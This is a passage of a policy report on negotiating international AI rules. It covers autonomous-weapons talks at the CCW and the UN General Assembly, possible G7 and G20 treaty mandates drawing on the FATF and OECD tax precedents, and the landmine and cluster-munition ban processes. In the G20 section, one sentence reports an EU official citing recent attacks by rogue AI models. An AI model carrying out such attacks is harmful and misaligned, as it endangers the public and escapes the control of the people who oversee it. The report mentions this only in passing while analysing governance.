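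The officials have a point, because the group previously only collected material for a text and must now write the whole text. By 2028 governments may have a draft that they could turn into a treaty fairly quickly. But the group must agree by consensus on both the text and the recommendation about its legal form, and the parties would then need consensus to adopt a protocol. One state can stop the process at any of these steps. The group also has 20 days for this work, ten fewer than it needed to agree on the elements.

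### The General Assembly's annual votes

Austria has led a parallel effort in New York. Every year since 2023, the General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons after a vote in the First Committee.

| Year | First Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | What states called for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
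| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | Completion of the expert group's elements |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Negotiations on an instrument by the parties to the CCW |

In 2023 states asked for a report, and on 29 October 2026 almost the same number went further and called on the CCW's parties to start negotiations. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, was one of five opponents in 2026, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. India had voted against the 2023 resolution because it was concerned that the Assembly would duplicate the work in Geneva.

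All but 30 UN members voted for the 2026 text, so more than 90 of the CCW's parties must have supported it. Three weeks later, those same governments could not get the word "negotiate" into the CCW decision in Geneva.

The New York consultations, held over two days in May 2025, let states outside the CCW take part but produced no draft or decision. Their main value to supporters of a treaty was probably to show that the Assembly could handle the subject if it had to.

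In 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They renewed their appeal in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). By November, the Associated Press described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations. Governments have neither concluded a treaty nor launched negotiations, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The deadline gave campaigners a date to organise around, but a Secretary-General cannot penalise governments for missing it.

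### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, recommend targets and plan supplies. The expert group does not cover systems that suggest targets to a human commander, although such a system might influence who is killed as much as an autonomous drone would. The Netherlands and South Korea therefore sponsored a separate resolution on AI in the military domain. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 in December 2025, arranging informal exchanges that took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026.

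Most states there wanted a new UN process open to every member, according to Just Security. Many favoured an open-ended working group, and several wanted it to focus on particular topics, such as designing responsible systems or building confidence between armed forces. A new process would bring scattered discussions into one place, but the proposals were for talks and recommendations, which fall far short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

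The three largest military powers responded differently. The United States had voted against the resolution, arguing that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty, and it did not attend in June. Russia had also voted against but attended. It said it would accept a dialogue based on consensus and proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block a result. Russia risked little by making this offer, because the United States had prevented the commission from meeting formally on new technologies earlier that year. China voted for the resolution, attended, and supported a new process.

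Outside the UN, the Netherlands started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya will host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. Companies and researchers attend alongside governments, which is useful because companies build much of the technology. Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, calls the process "destructive". The summits have no authority to open treaty talks, and Just Security suggests the hosts now need to think about what the summits add to a UN process.

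### Whether to move to the Assembly

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. The General Assembly is the obvious place, since it decides by vote and includes the states that never joined the CCW. Governments have left consensus forums before. The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty took a blocked text to the Assembly, and earlier groups of states negotiated bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW.

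However, such a move has less support than the 163 votes in October, because those states called for negotiations within the CCW and many want to stay there. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned the September meeting that moving the subject to another forum could deepen divisions. South Korea made a similar argument, and Japan and the United Kingdom also stressed the value of the CCW. A resolution opening talks in New York would probably still pass, but by a much smaller margin and without several of the countries that develop advanced weapons.

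Japan's situation shows why they hesitate. Neither its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea nor its ally, the United States, voted for the October text. If Japan joined a treaty without them, it would give up weapons that those neighbours could keep. 日本時事新聞 makes this case for staying with the consensus forum, where all the main powers except North Korea take part.

But a CCW protocol would not bind those powers either unless they chose to join it. The consensus rule brings them into the negotiations and gives them control over the text, but it does not commit them to ratify. More than ten years of talks under that rule have produced no new legal obligation on autonomous weapons. Supporters of the CCW argue that the main powers would ignore an Assembly treaty, but on present evidence those powers would not allow a CCW protocol to be adopted.

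It is less clear how much an Assembly treaty would achieve. Armies that are fighting now or expect to fight soon are unlikely to give up useful weapons just because other states have banned them. The treaty might have more effect on countries that buy weapons or build simpler ones. Autonomous drones are far cheaper than nuclear weapons and many more states can make them, so a ban among a hundred states would cover more potential producers than the nuclear ban does. It could also limit what its parties supplied to others. Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance, because a software update can make an operator-controlled drone autonomous.

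A treaty that set a clear standard for a hundred states would be worth having, but it would not remove the danger that most worries its supporters, a war between major powers with autonomous weapons on both sides. Only rules that those powers accept could do that, and for now they reject even the word "negotiate". But if supporters wait for them, armed forces will have invested more in the weapons by 2028 and will be less willing to give them up.

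As a compromise, Just Security suggests a new UN process that would require consensus for any outcome, so that the United States and Russia might take part. This could work for discussions of military AI in general, but any state could still veto a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Sponsors could instead use the Assembly to put pressure on the talks in Geneva. In October 2027 they could propose a resolution asking for the expert group's report to come to New York as well, and committing the Assembly to open negotiations if the group has not recommended a protocol by the end of 2028. States that prefer the CCW, such as South Africa, would find this easier to support than leaving at once. Russia and the United States could still refuse a protocol, but their refusal would no longer stop negotiations.

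Until at least 2028, governments that want to exclude military AI from a general AI treaty can argue that talks in Geneva already cover it, and cite India's warning against parallel rules in support. Sponsors who need those governments' votes will probably accept the exclusion.

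## What a G7 or G20 mandate can do

In Geneva, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations. Presidents and prime ministers set such instructions, so an agreement among them can unblock talks when diplomats cannot. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The G20 adds China, India, Russia, Brazil and eight other countries, along with the African Union.

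Neither the G7 nor the G20 can run a treaty negotiation, but their leaders can agree that one should take place and then use their influence in an organisation that has the staff and procedures to run it. They have done this successfully for tax. On AI, they have so far agreed only on voluntary texts.

### How the two groups decide

According to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, the G7 "has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". In the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which assesses the group's first 20 leaders' summits, members similarly describe the G20 as informal because it has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Members of either group could sign a treaty with each other, but they would do so as individual states.

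One country holds the presidency of each group for about a year. It sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. Each leader appoints a sherpa, an official who negotiates the summit's texts beforehand, so leaders seldom draft anything themselves. The G20 has a separate track for finance ministries and central banks. Its sherpa and finance tracks involve more than 100 meetings of officials, according to *The G20*, an explainer by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA).

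Both groups work by consensus, but neither has rules of procedure that define it, and members have sometimes improvised. The G20's 2017 Hamburg declaration recorded separately that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement and that the other leaders still supported it. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and objected to a joint declaration, but most of the other members adopted one anyway. A presidency that cannot get agreement may also publish a summary in its own name, which does not commit the other members.

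Summit declarations are not legally binding. SAIIA expects each government to carry out most but not all of what it has agreed. But the German Federal Ministry of Health notes that other countries and organisations take notice of G7 declarations because of the members' combined political and economic weight. In 2025 the G7 countries produced about 45 per cent of the world's economic output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

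Leaders usually hand detailed work to their ministers or to an international organisation. The OECD is a common choice because it has several thousand staff and most G7 governments trust it. The leaders cannot give it orders, because its own members must approve the work in the relevant committee, but governments that have just promised something at a summit will normally vote for the work.

The lack of a secretariat makes it hard to keep a project going from one presidency to the next. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, a study of the G20, describes two substitutes, the sherpas and a "troika" of the past, present and future presidencies. Both depend on goodwill. When the United States took over on 1 December 2025, it gained control of the G20's website and deleted South Africa's records, including the 30-page Johannesburg declaration, according to Daily Maverick, a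 South African news site. About two weeks earlier, the South African G20 Presidency had published a recommendation that the group set up a central online archive. Any mandate for AI talks would need to be based outside the G20, or a later presidency could drop it.

### The Financial Action Task Force: standards without a treaty

At their Paris summit in July 1989, G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to deal with money laundering. A few lines of the summit's economic declaration set out the participants (the summit countries and others with an interest in the problem), the subject, the government that would call the first meeting (France) and a deadline of April 1990 for a report. Fifteen countries and the European Commission took part. The task force finished on time and made 40 recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious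 transactions.

The leaders had not asked for a treaty, and the task force has never written one, but it did rely on an existing one. A UN convention on drug trafficking, concluded in December 1988, already required its parties to make laundering drug money a crime, and the task force began by urging countries to ratify it. The task force could therefore concentrate on what banks and their supervisors should do. It has since rewritten its recommendations several times without needing ratification.

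More than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to these standards, most through regional bodies modelled on the FATF. One reason is peer review, in which experts from other countries examine a government's laws, visit to check whether officials apply them, and publish a report with a rating for each recommendation. Countries that do badly and do not improve may be put on a public list. Banks then ask more questions about payments to and from those countries, or avoid them, so a listing costs the country money even though it carries no legal penalty.

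Some governments have changed their laws quickly under this pressure. The first list, in June 2000, had 15 entries, including Russia and Israel. Russia passed a money-laundering law the following year, left the list in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003. The other members suspended it in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine. South Africa amended five laws at the end of 2022 to try to avoid being listed, but the task force still put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025.

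The pressure works less well on the most powerful member, because banks won't treat the United States as a high-risk country. Reviewers criticised it in 2006 and again in 2016 because its states let people set up companies without revealing who owned them. A bill to fix this became law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the reporting requirement, which removed most of the law's effect.

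Leaders could set up a similar task force for AI with a paragraph in a summit declaration. Its standards might cover testing models before release, protecting them against theft, and reporting serious incidents, and its reviewers could check whether governments enforced them. But the FATF's lists matter because banks everywhere want access to dollars and to the large financial centres. For AI, the equivalent would be access to advanced chips and cloud services, much of which the United States controls. The system would then put the least pressure on the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and the most on countries with little advanced AI.

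That is a serious weakness, and a task force would be a poor way to get standards that the American government did not want. If American officials did want common standards, though, it would be a quick way to spread them, and it would suit a subject whose technical requirements change every few months.

### The tax-avoidance convention: a treaty the G20 helped to start

The G20's best precedent for a treaty mandate is its work on multinational companies that shift their profits to low-tax countries. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments needed revenue, and news reports that some large companies paid little tax had angered voters. G20 leaders took up the subject in 2012 and in 2013 endorsed an OECD plan with 15 actions, the last of which was to develop a multilateral treaty.

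Governments had about 3,000 bilateral tax treaties, many with the same loopholes, and amending them one at a time would have taken decades. The convention let governments amend many of them at once. Each party lists the treaties it wants to change, and the convention changes a treaty only if both countries have listed it.

In February 2015, the OECD's tax committee approved a mandate for a group to negotiate the convention, and G20 finance ministers endorsed it. Any interested country could join on an equal footing, including those outside both the OECD and the G20. China, India and many smaller developing countries took part.

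| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | G20 finance ministers endorse the OECD's 15-point plan |
| February 2015 | They endorse the mandate to negotiate a convention |
| May 2015 | The negotiating group first meets |
| November 2016 | More than 100 jurisdictions conclude the text |
| June 2017 | 67 governments sign or are represented at the first signing ceremony |
| July 2018 | The convention enters into force after five ratifications |

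The negotiators needed 18 months, which is fast for a treaty of this size. It helped that the OECD had maintained a model tax treaty since the 1960s, so officials shared a vocabulary and knew which clauses caused trouble. By October 2015 they also had detailed reports on the other actions in the plan, which contained much of the wording the convention would need. The OECD's tax staff could prepare drafts, and most of the delegates were specialists who had negotiated tax treaties with each other before. Because the subject was technical, few politicians outside finance ministries took much interest in it.

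The convention was also flexible. Parties had to accept minimum standards on preventing treaty abuse and settling disputes, but they could opt out of many other provisions. Binding arbitration was optional, and only about 25 governments chose it at first. A government that disliked one of the optional provisions could therefore sign without it instead of blocking it for everyone.

The United States took part in the negotiations but did not sign. Its officials said that American tax treaties already contained most of the protections. The Senate was also an obstacle. It had approved no tax treaties since 2010, because one senator objected to their effect on financial privacy, and it approved no more until 2019. The convention worked without the United States because other countries could use it to amend their treaties with each other.

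The next G20 tax treaty fared worse for that reason. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed on a broader reform, and G20 leaders endorsed it. One part would have let countries tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits according to where their customers were. This part needed a new convention, which officials published in October 2023. The convention could not enter into force without the United States, where many of these companies have their headquarters. Governments missed their mid-2024 deadline for opening it to signature, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States.

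Both negotiations had OECD staff, G20 endorsement and mostly the same participants. Unlike the earlier treaty, the later one needed US ratification and would have cost the United States revenue. A treaty limiting frontier AI would be much closer to the later one. A treaty on technical cooperation, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents, could resemble the earlier one, particularly if states could opt out of individual provisions.

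An AI negotiation would also start with less technical agreement than the tax talks did. Tax officials shared an understanding of "permanent establishment" even when they disagreed about a clause, but governments have no comparable definition of a dangerous AI capability and no settled way to test for one. National AI safety institutes and the OECD have done some of the preparatory work, but a mandate that relied on it would probably need to allow a year or two for further technical work.

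### The G7's record on AI

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. They asked ministers to discuss generative AI with the OECD's help and to report by the end of the year. On 30 October 2023, the leaders published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

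The G7's voluntary code of conduct asks developers to test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect models against theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The leaders allowed each jurisdiction to apply the code in its own way, so the EU could continue with its AI Act while the United States relied on companies' promises. They finished the code in five months, largely because no member had to change its laws.

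In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to show how far companies followed the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About 20 organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but no leading Chinese developer did. The framework makes companies easier to compare and could supply some of the information treaty negotiators would want. It has no equivalent of the FATF's peer review, because companies write the reports and no government has to defend its own record.

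G7 leaders then turned their attention elsewhere. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they issued a statement on "AI for prosperity", mostly about helping governments and small businesses use AI. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, around the time of the G7's digital ministers' meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when leaders met in Évian, France, a month later, none of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima Process.

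The leaders at Évian discussed AI over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce. They talked about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. France also brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions. In one of the summit's nine declarations, leaders called for a safer internet for minors. Tanner and colleagues report commitments on age-appropriate AI systems and on AI-generated child abuse material, and a move from separate national rules towards compatible ones.

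Child safety may be the easiest subject for a binding G7 agreement. Voters care about it, no government openly opposes it, and companies would often prefer one set of rules to several. A treaty on it would be useful, but it would do little about the risks that make people want limits on frontier AI. The G7 also seems to have little need for a new treaty, since the Council of Europe already has a convention on the sexual abuse of children that non-members can join.

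The Hiroshima process may continue even though G7 leaders did not mention it. The OECD can run the reporting framework without new instructions from them, and companies may keep reporting because their customers expect it. But leaders who no longer mention their own voluntary code are unlikely to ask for a treaty soon.

### The G20's record on AI

The G20's first text on AI came from the OECD, which in May 2019 adopted principles including transparency, human-centred values and accountability. A month later, under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers adopted them almost unchanged, and leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit. China, Russia and India thereby accepted principles written in an organisation to which they did not belong. They could do so because the principles did not commit any state to a particular law.

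| Date | Group | Main content on AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20, Osaka | Principles drawn from those of the OECD |
| September 2023 | G20, New Delhi | A "pro-innovation" approach that takes account of risks |
| October 2023 | G7, Hiroshima Process | Guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers |
| November 2024 | G20, Rio de Janeiro | Support for the UN's role in AI cooperation, alongside other forums |
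| June 2025 | G7, Kananaskis | Wider use of AI by governments and small businesses |
| November 2025 | G20, Johannesburg | Help for African countries to develop and use AI |
| June 2026 | G7, Évian | Safer AI for children |
| September 2026 | G20 ministers, Chapel Hill | National rules and faster adoption |

The G20's emphasis has changed with its presidency. India, Brazil and South Africa, which held it from 2023 to 2025, gave more attention to access and development. Under Brazil, science and technology ministers met in Maceió in September 2024, and their declaration covered AI for "inclusive sustainable development" (G20, 2024). South Africa set up a task force on AI, whose final meeting produced only a *Chair's Statement* (2025). In it, South Africa supported global AI governance with meaningful participation by developing countries and recalled the UN's Global Digital Compact.

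These texts repeatedly refer to the 2019 principles, and even the United States agreed to mention them in September 2026. The principles have lasted through seven years and several changes of government. But the G20 has not asked anyone in that time to turn them into obligations, and no declaration so far contains a treaty mandate.

### The American presidency and the Miami summit

The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026. In *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced three themes: deregulation, energy supply, and new technology and innovation. He cut the number of working groups from more than 20 to four. Members had complained in the G20@20 review that the agenda was too broad, so many of them would have accepted some cuts.

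South Africa's exclusion was much more unusual. After the Johannesburg summit, President Trump wrote that the country "will NOT be receiving an invitation to the 2026 G20" (Fortune, 2025). He repeated his claim that white Afrikaners were being violently persecuted, which South Africa rejects as baseless, and complained that South Africa had refused to hand over the presidency to a US embassy official. Rubio extended the exclusion to the whole year and invited Poland. Kesaobaka Nancy Mopipi, a researcher at SAIIA, said no host had ever shut out a member like this, according to eNCA's *SA snubbed as US hosts first G20 meeting*.

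Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to ask Trump to reconsider South Africa's exclusion. Every other member still sent representatives to the first sherpas' meeting in Washington in December 2025, The Guardian (Nigeria) reported. On 20 November 2026 South Africa was still not on the list for the summit, according to Menéndez in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. The group has no charter under which South Africa could appeal.

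*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for giving more weight to public trust and safety. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, joined by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk.

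Ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which do not mention AI by name. They supported applying existing rules for each sector where appropriate and limiting new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately handle. They asked governments to consider what a society loses when it delays a technology. They also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions, and proposed only voluntary international cooperation.

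The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the G20 principles as calling on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text contains no such request. Other governments may have negotiated it away, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree had taken an "enormous amount of work". He also said that every G20 nation had endorsed the principles, but the ministers wrote only as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", presumably because South Africa was not there.

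In a longer statement issued with the principles, the G20 ministers said that they aimed to build their "own sovereign policy frameworks" and that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs. Consumer choice is poorly suited to dealing with a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because most of the people at risk would not be its customers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, addressed this kind of risk more directly after the meeting, telling Bloomberg that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely, though agreement among so many countries was difficult.

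China and Russia both backed the principles, and in November Russia asked the General Assembly's Second Committee to affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can defend its sovereignty and still want the UN to host the debate. But they suggest that support for a non-binding G20 text is weak evidence of how a government will behave elsewhere. The principles do not prevent any member from voting for a treaty mandate at the UN, though opponents will quote the passage on sovereignty.

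G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami, and are due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. Preparations have shown no sign of a treaty mandate. In July, two delegation members said the United States wanted to narrow the leaders' declaration to immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", according to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026). Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) reports that the sherpas discussed the draft again at their third meeting, in Washington, and that Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, briefed reporters afterwards.

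AI may still come up at the Miami summit, and *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect it to be a major topic. If Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, both attend, a private understanding between them would matter more than anything in the declaration. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs points out that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders last all attended a G20 summit in 2019, and that none of them went to Johannesburg. Trump and Xi could also meet elsewhere, so the G20 would deserve only limited credit for an understanding between them.

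### What a G7 mandate would need

For a G7 mandate to be useful, leaders would need to say that they want a legally binding instrument, name its subject, choose an organisation to host the talks, invite other countries and set a deadline. The FATF's founding paragraph covered most of these points in three sentences, although it called only for a report. Ministers would then have to propose a matching decision to the host organisation's members.

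The OECD would be the natural host for the negotiations. It wrote the AI principles on which the G20 based its own, runs the Hiroshima reporting framework and has included non-members in treaty talks before. The G7 could instead ask the General Assembly to open the negotiations, much as its leaders supported a UN climate convention at the end of the 1980s. The proposal would then face the voting problems described earlier, but it would start with the support of seven rich countries.

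A G7 mandate would need every leader's agreement, which is the main obstacle. The United States opposes even the UN's discussion forum on AI, and it takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so a mandate for a broad treaty that year is very unlikely. The United Kingdom, which follows in 2028, has a national institute that tests frontier models and some experience of hosting AI diplomacy. It would still need American consent for a mandate, but it could at least put the question on the agenda.

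The other six members and the EU could negotiate a treaty without the United States. They would not be acting as the G7, though they might use its meetings. Such a treaty might set conditions for AI products sold in their markets, but it would not cover the laboratories that develop most frontier models.

### What a G20 mandate would need

The G20 would be a better place to start if the treaty had to include China. Its leaders would have to make the same decisions, but choosing a host would be harder because China does not belong to the OECD and usually prefers the UN for AI. China did take part in negotiating the tax convention at the OECD and signed it in 2017, so it could accept a negotiating group there if non-members had equal rights and a say in who chaired it. India, Brazil and South Africa would probably want the same terms.

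A mandate that asked the General Assembly to start talks would avoid the argument about the OECD. It could also help sponsors in the Assembly, who can win a vote without knowing whether the main AI powers will negotiate seriously. A G20 text with American and Chinese support would settle that before the vote. But opponents of consensus mandates fairly object that if the G20's sherpas had to agree on every word, they might produce a text like the plastics mandate, which governments read in incompatible ways.

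The G20's calendar is somewhat more promising than the G7's. The United Kingdom is due to hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and South Korea in 2028. Those two years cover the review of the Global Digital Compact, and South Korea also provides a co-chair for the next UN dialogue. Either presidency could ask experts to prepare options for a treaty on one narrow subject and present those options to leaders a year later. The tax convention followed a similar path, and its negotiating mandate came about 19 months after the plan was endorsed.

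Finance might be a good place to begin. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to monitor risks to the global financial system. Around the start of September 2026, the Board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan. Finance ministers know each other, have a body they trust and would suffer directly from an attack on banks. They could agree on common security requirements without waiting for a general AI treaty, though they would probably do so through standards rather than a treaty of their own, as they usually have in banking.

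Most members might also try to adopt an AI mandate over an American objection, as they did with the Johannesburg declaration. This could work for a treaty on access to AI or on consumer protection. But a mandate to negotiate limits on frontier development would then lack American participation, which was the reason for using the G20.

### Whether the clubs are too exclusive

The usual objection to both groups is that they make rules for countries that have no say. The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. The G20's members have most of the world's population, but well over 100 UN members belong to neither group, though the EU or the African Union represents some of them. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being*, a report for the World Internet Conference in China, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for a system centred on the UN.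 They worry that AI governance is already fragmented and that countries with less advanced AI have little influence over it.

Who gets to make a rule is partly a question of fairness and partly a practical one, because governments that dislike how others made a rule may refuse to follow it or try to replace it. Something like this happened with international tax rules. The OECD and the G20 settled their 15-point plan in 2015 and only in 2016 invited all other countries to join the body that would carry it out, provided they accepted the plan's minimum standards. Many developing countries joined, but the dispute over who should write tax rules continued. The African Group later took the subject to the UN, where it won the mandate for a new convention.

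Supporters of the G7 and G20 reply that their members are the states able to do something about advanced AI. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. An agreement that bound those two countries would cover about nine tenths of that computing power. A treaty ratified by all 191 other UN members but not by these two would leave out most of the dangerous development.

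On those figures, the argument from capacity supports the G20 much more strongly than the G7, which lacks China. It supports direct talks between the United States and China more strongly still, since those talks don't need the G20's other 19 members. Even the G20 leaves out part of the chip supply chain, because Taiwan belongs to neither group and the Netherlands doesn't belong to either in its own right.

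The reply also depends on the G7 and G20 still being able to produce results. In the South African G20 Presidency's review, members agreed that the G20 had become less effective, and most blamed geopolitical tension, a broad agenda and poor continuity. *Globale Ordnungspolitik in der Krise*, written by Rieck Moncayo and Rischbieter for a German political foundation, argues that the group's decisions are often vague and have no effect, and that this damages its legitimacy. People have less reason to tolerate an exclusive group that publishes long declarations than one that solved a financial crisis.

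The strength of the objection therefore depends on the treaty. The few states that can carry out the largest training runs could reasonably agree first on a limit to them, especially if others could join later and see the evidence of compliance. Most countries would gain some safety and give up very little. A framework convention on AI in courts, schools and workplaces would require every government to apply the rules at home, so leaving most of them out of the drafting would be hard to justify.

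Opening the negotiations to every interested country would answer much of the objection, as it did for the tax convention in 2015. A G20 presidency that wanted to do this for AI would first have to restore the group's full membership. South Africa, the only African country with its own seat, will not be at the Miami summit, though the African Union will. Developing countries would have good reason to doubt an offer of equal participation from a group that let its host exclude a member for a year.

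## How a group of states can start its own treaty process

States that cannot get a mandate from the General Assembly, the G7 or the G20 can authorise negotiations themselves, without any organisation's approval. One government invites others to a conference and sends them a draft declaration beforehand. The states that endorse it commit to negotiating a treaty on a particular subject by a particular date. They meet over the following months to discuss a draft treaty, then adopt the treaty at a final conference under rules that the participants have chosen.

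Groups of states have banned antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) in this way. They acted because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that now deals with autonomous weapons, could not agree on a ban by consensus. Both negotiations finished quickly, but without most of the largest military powers.

### Landmines: from Ottawa to Oslo

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after a war. In May 1996, the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them, although more than 40 states already supported a ban. According to the arms lawyer Casey-Maslen, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, and his staff had seen that the CCW's consensus rule would keep blocking a ban. Canada offered to host a meeting of governments that wanted to go further.

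Fifty states took part in that meeting, in Ottawa in October 1996, and another 24, including Russia and India, came as observers. The participants, among them the United States, committed themselves to "the earliest possible conclusion of a legally binding international agreement" but set no date. In his closing speech, Axworthy invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign the treaty. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that this surprised the governments present. *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada* (Moher, 1996) reproduces the conference's action plan, which included the date and asked Austria to write a first draft. The plan was a chairman's document, so Canada probably did not need every participant to agree to its wording.

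A core group of states from several regions then organised the process and recruited others. It included Canada, Mexico, South Africa, the Philippines and six European countries (Norway, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands), according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*. In December 1996 the General Assembly urged states to "pursue vigorously" a treaty banning the mines, with ten states abstaining and none voting against. The resolution was not a mandate for the Ottawa process, because the Assembly did not say where the talks should take place. The core group could still cite it as evidence of worldwide support.

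Austria circulated its first draft within weeks of the Ottawa conference and revised it twice. Representatives of 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries attended a German meeting on verification in April. Governments had been commenting on a treaty text for months before they had to decide whether to negotiate.

They made that decision in Brussels in June. The Brussels Declaration, which appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat* (1997), is the closest thing the process had to a negotiating mandate. In it, governments listed the essential elements of the treaty, sent the Austrian draft to a conference that Norway had called in Oslo, and aimed to sign the result in Ottawa before the end of the year. Of the 156 states at the meeting, 97 endorsed the declaration. The organisers had thought 45 would be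 enough to make the process credible.

Endorsing the Brussels Declaration also gave a state a vote at the Oslo conference. Under Norway's rules, only states that had endorsed it were full participants, and the rest could only observe. If the participants could not reach consensus, they would decide by a two-thirds majority. A government that wanted to weaken the treaty as a full participant therefore first had to accept the aim of a total ban.

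The United States was not on the Brussels list in June, but in August it announced it would take part fully. In Oslo it asked to keep using mines in Korea, to keep an anti-tank system that included antipersonnel mines, and to be able to withdraw if attacked. Australia, Germany and Spain supported some of these requests. African states made up about a third of the participants and included some of the most heavily mined countries. They opposed the requests and had enough votes to prevent a two-thirds majority. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), the United States withdrew rather than force a vote it expected to lose.

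The conference never voted on anything. Its chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, judged what the majority wanted and proceeded on that basis. The voting rule still shaped the outcome, because every delegation could estimate how a vote would go. Some delegates also argued that concessions to the United States were pointless, since China and Russia would not sign even a much weaker text.

The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, less than a year after the first Ottawa meeting. In December, 122 countries signed it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

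### Cluster munitions: from Oslo to Dublin

A cluster munition is a container that scatters explosive bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and kill or injure people who find them later. Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. That November, about 30 countries called for action under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but its parties agreed only to more expert discussions. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference.

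Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007, and all but Poland, Romania and Japan approved the final declaration, Swissinfo reported. The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' one-page *Oslo Declaration* (2007) committed states to "conclude by 2008 a legally binding international instrument" and listed the next three meetings, so this time the deadline was in the text that governments endorsed.

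The declaration covered only cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and governments had not agreed which ones did. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had used or produced the weapons, could therefore endorse it while hoping to keep some of theirs. The plastics mandate was similarly vague about production. But the cluster munitions process had a deadline, a core group that controlled the draft, and a final conference that could vote, so no government could keep the question open indefinitely.

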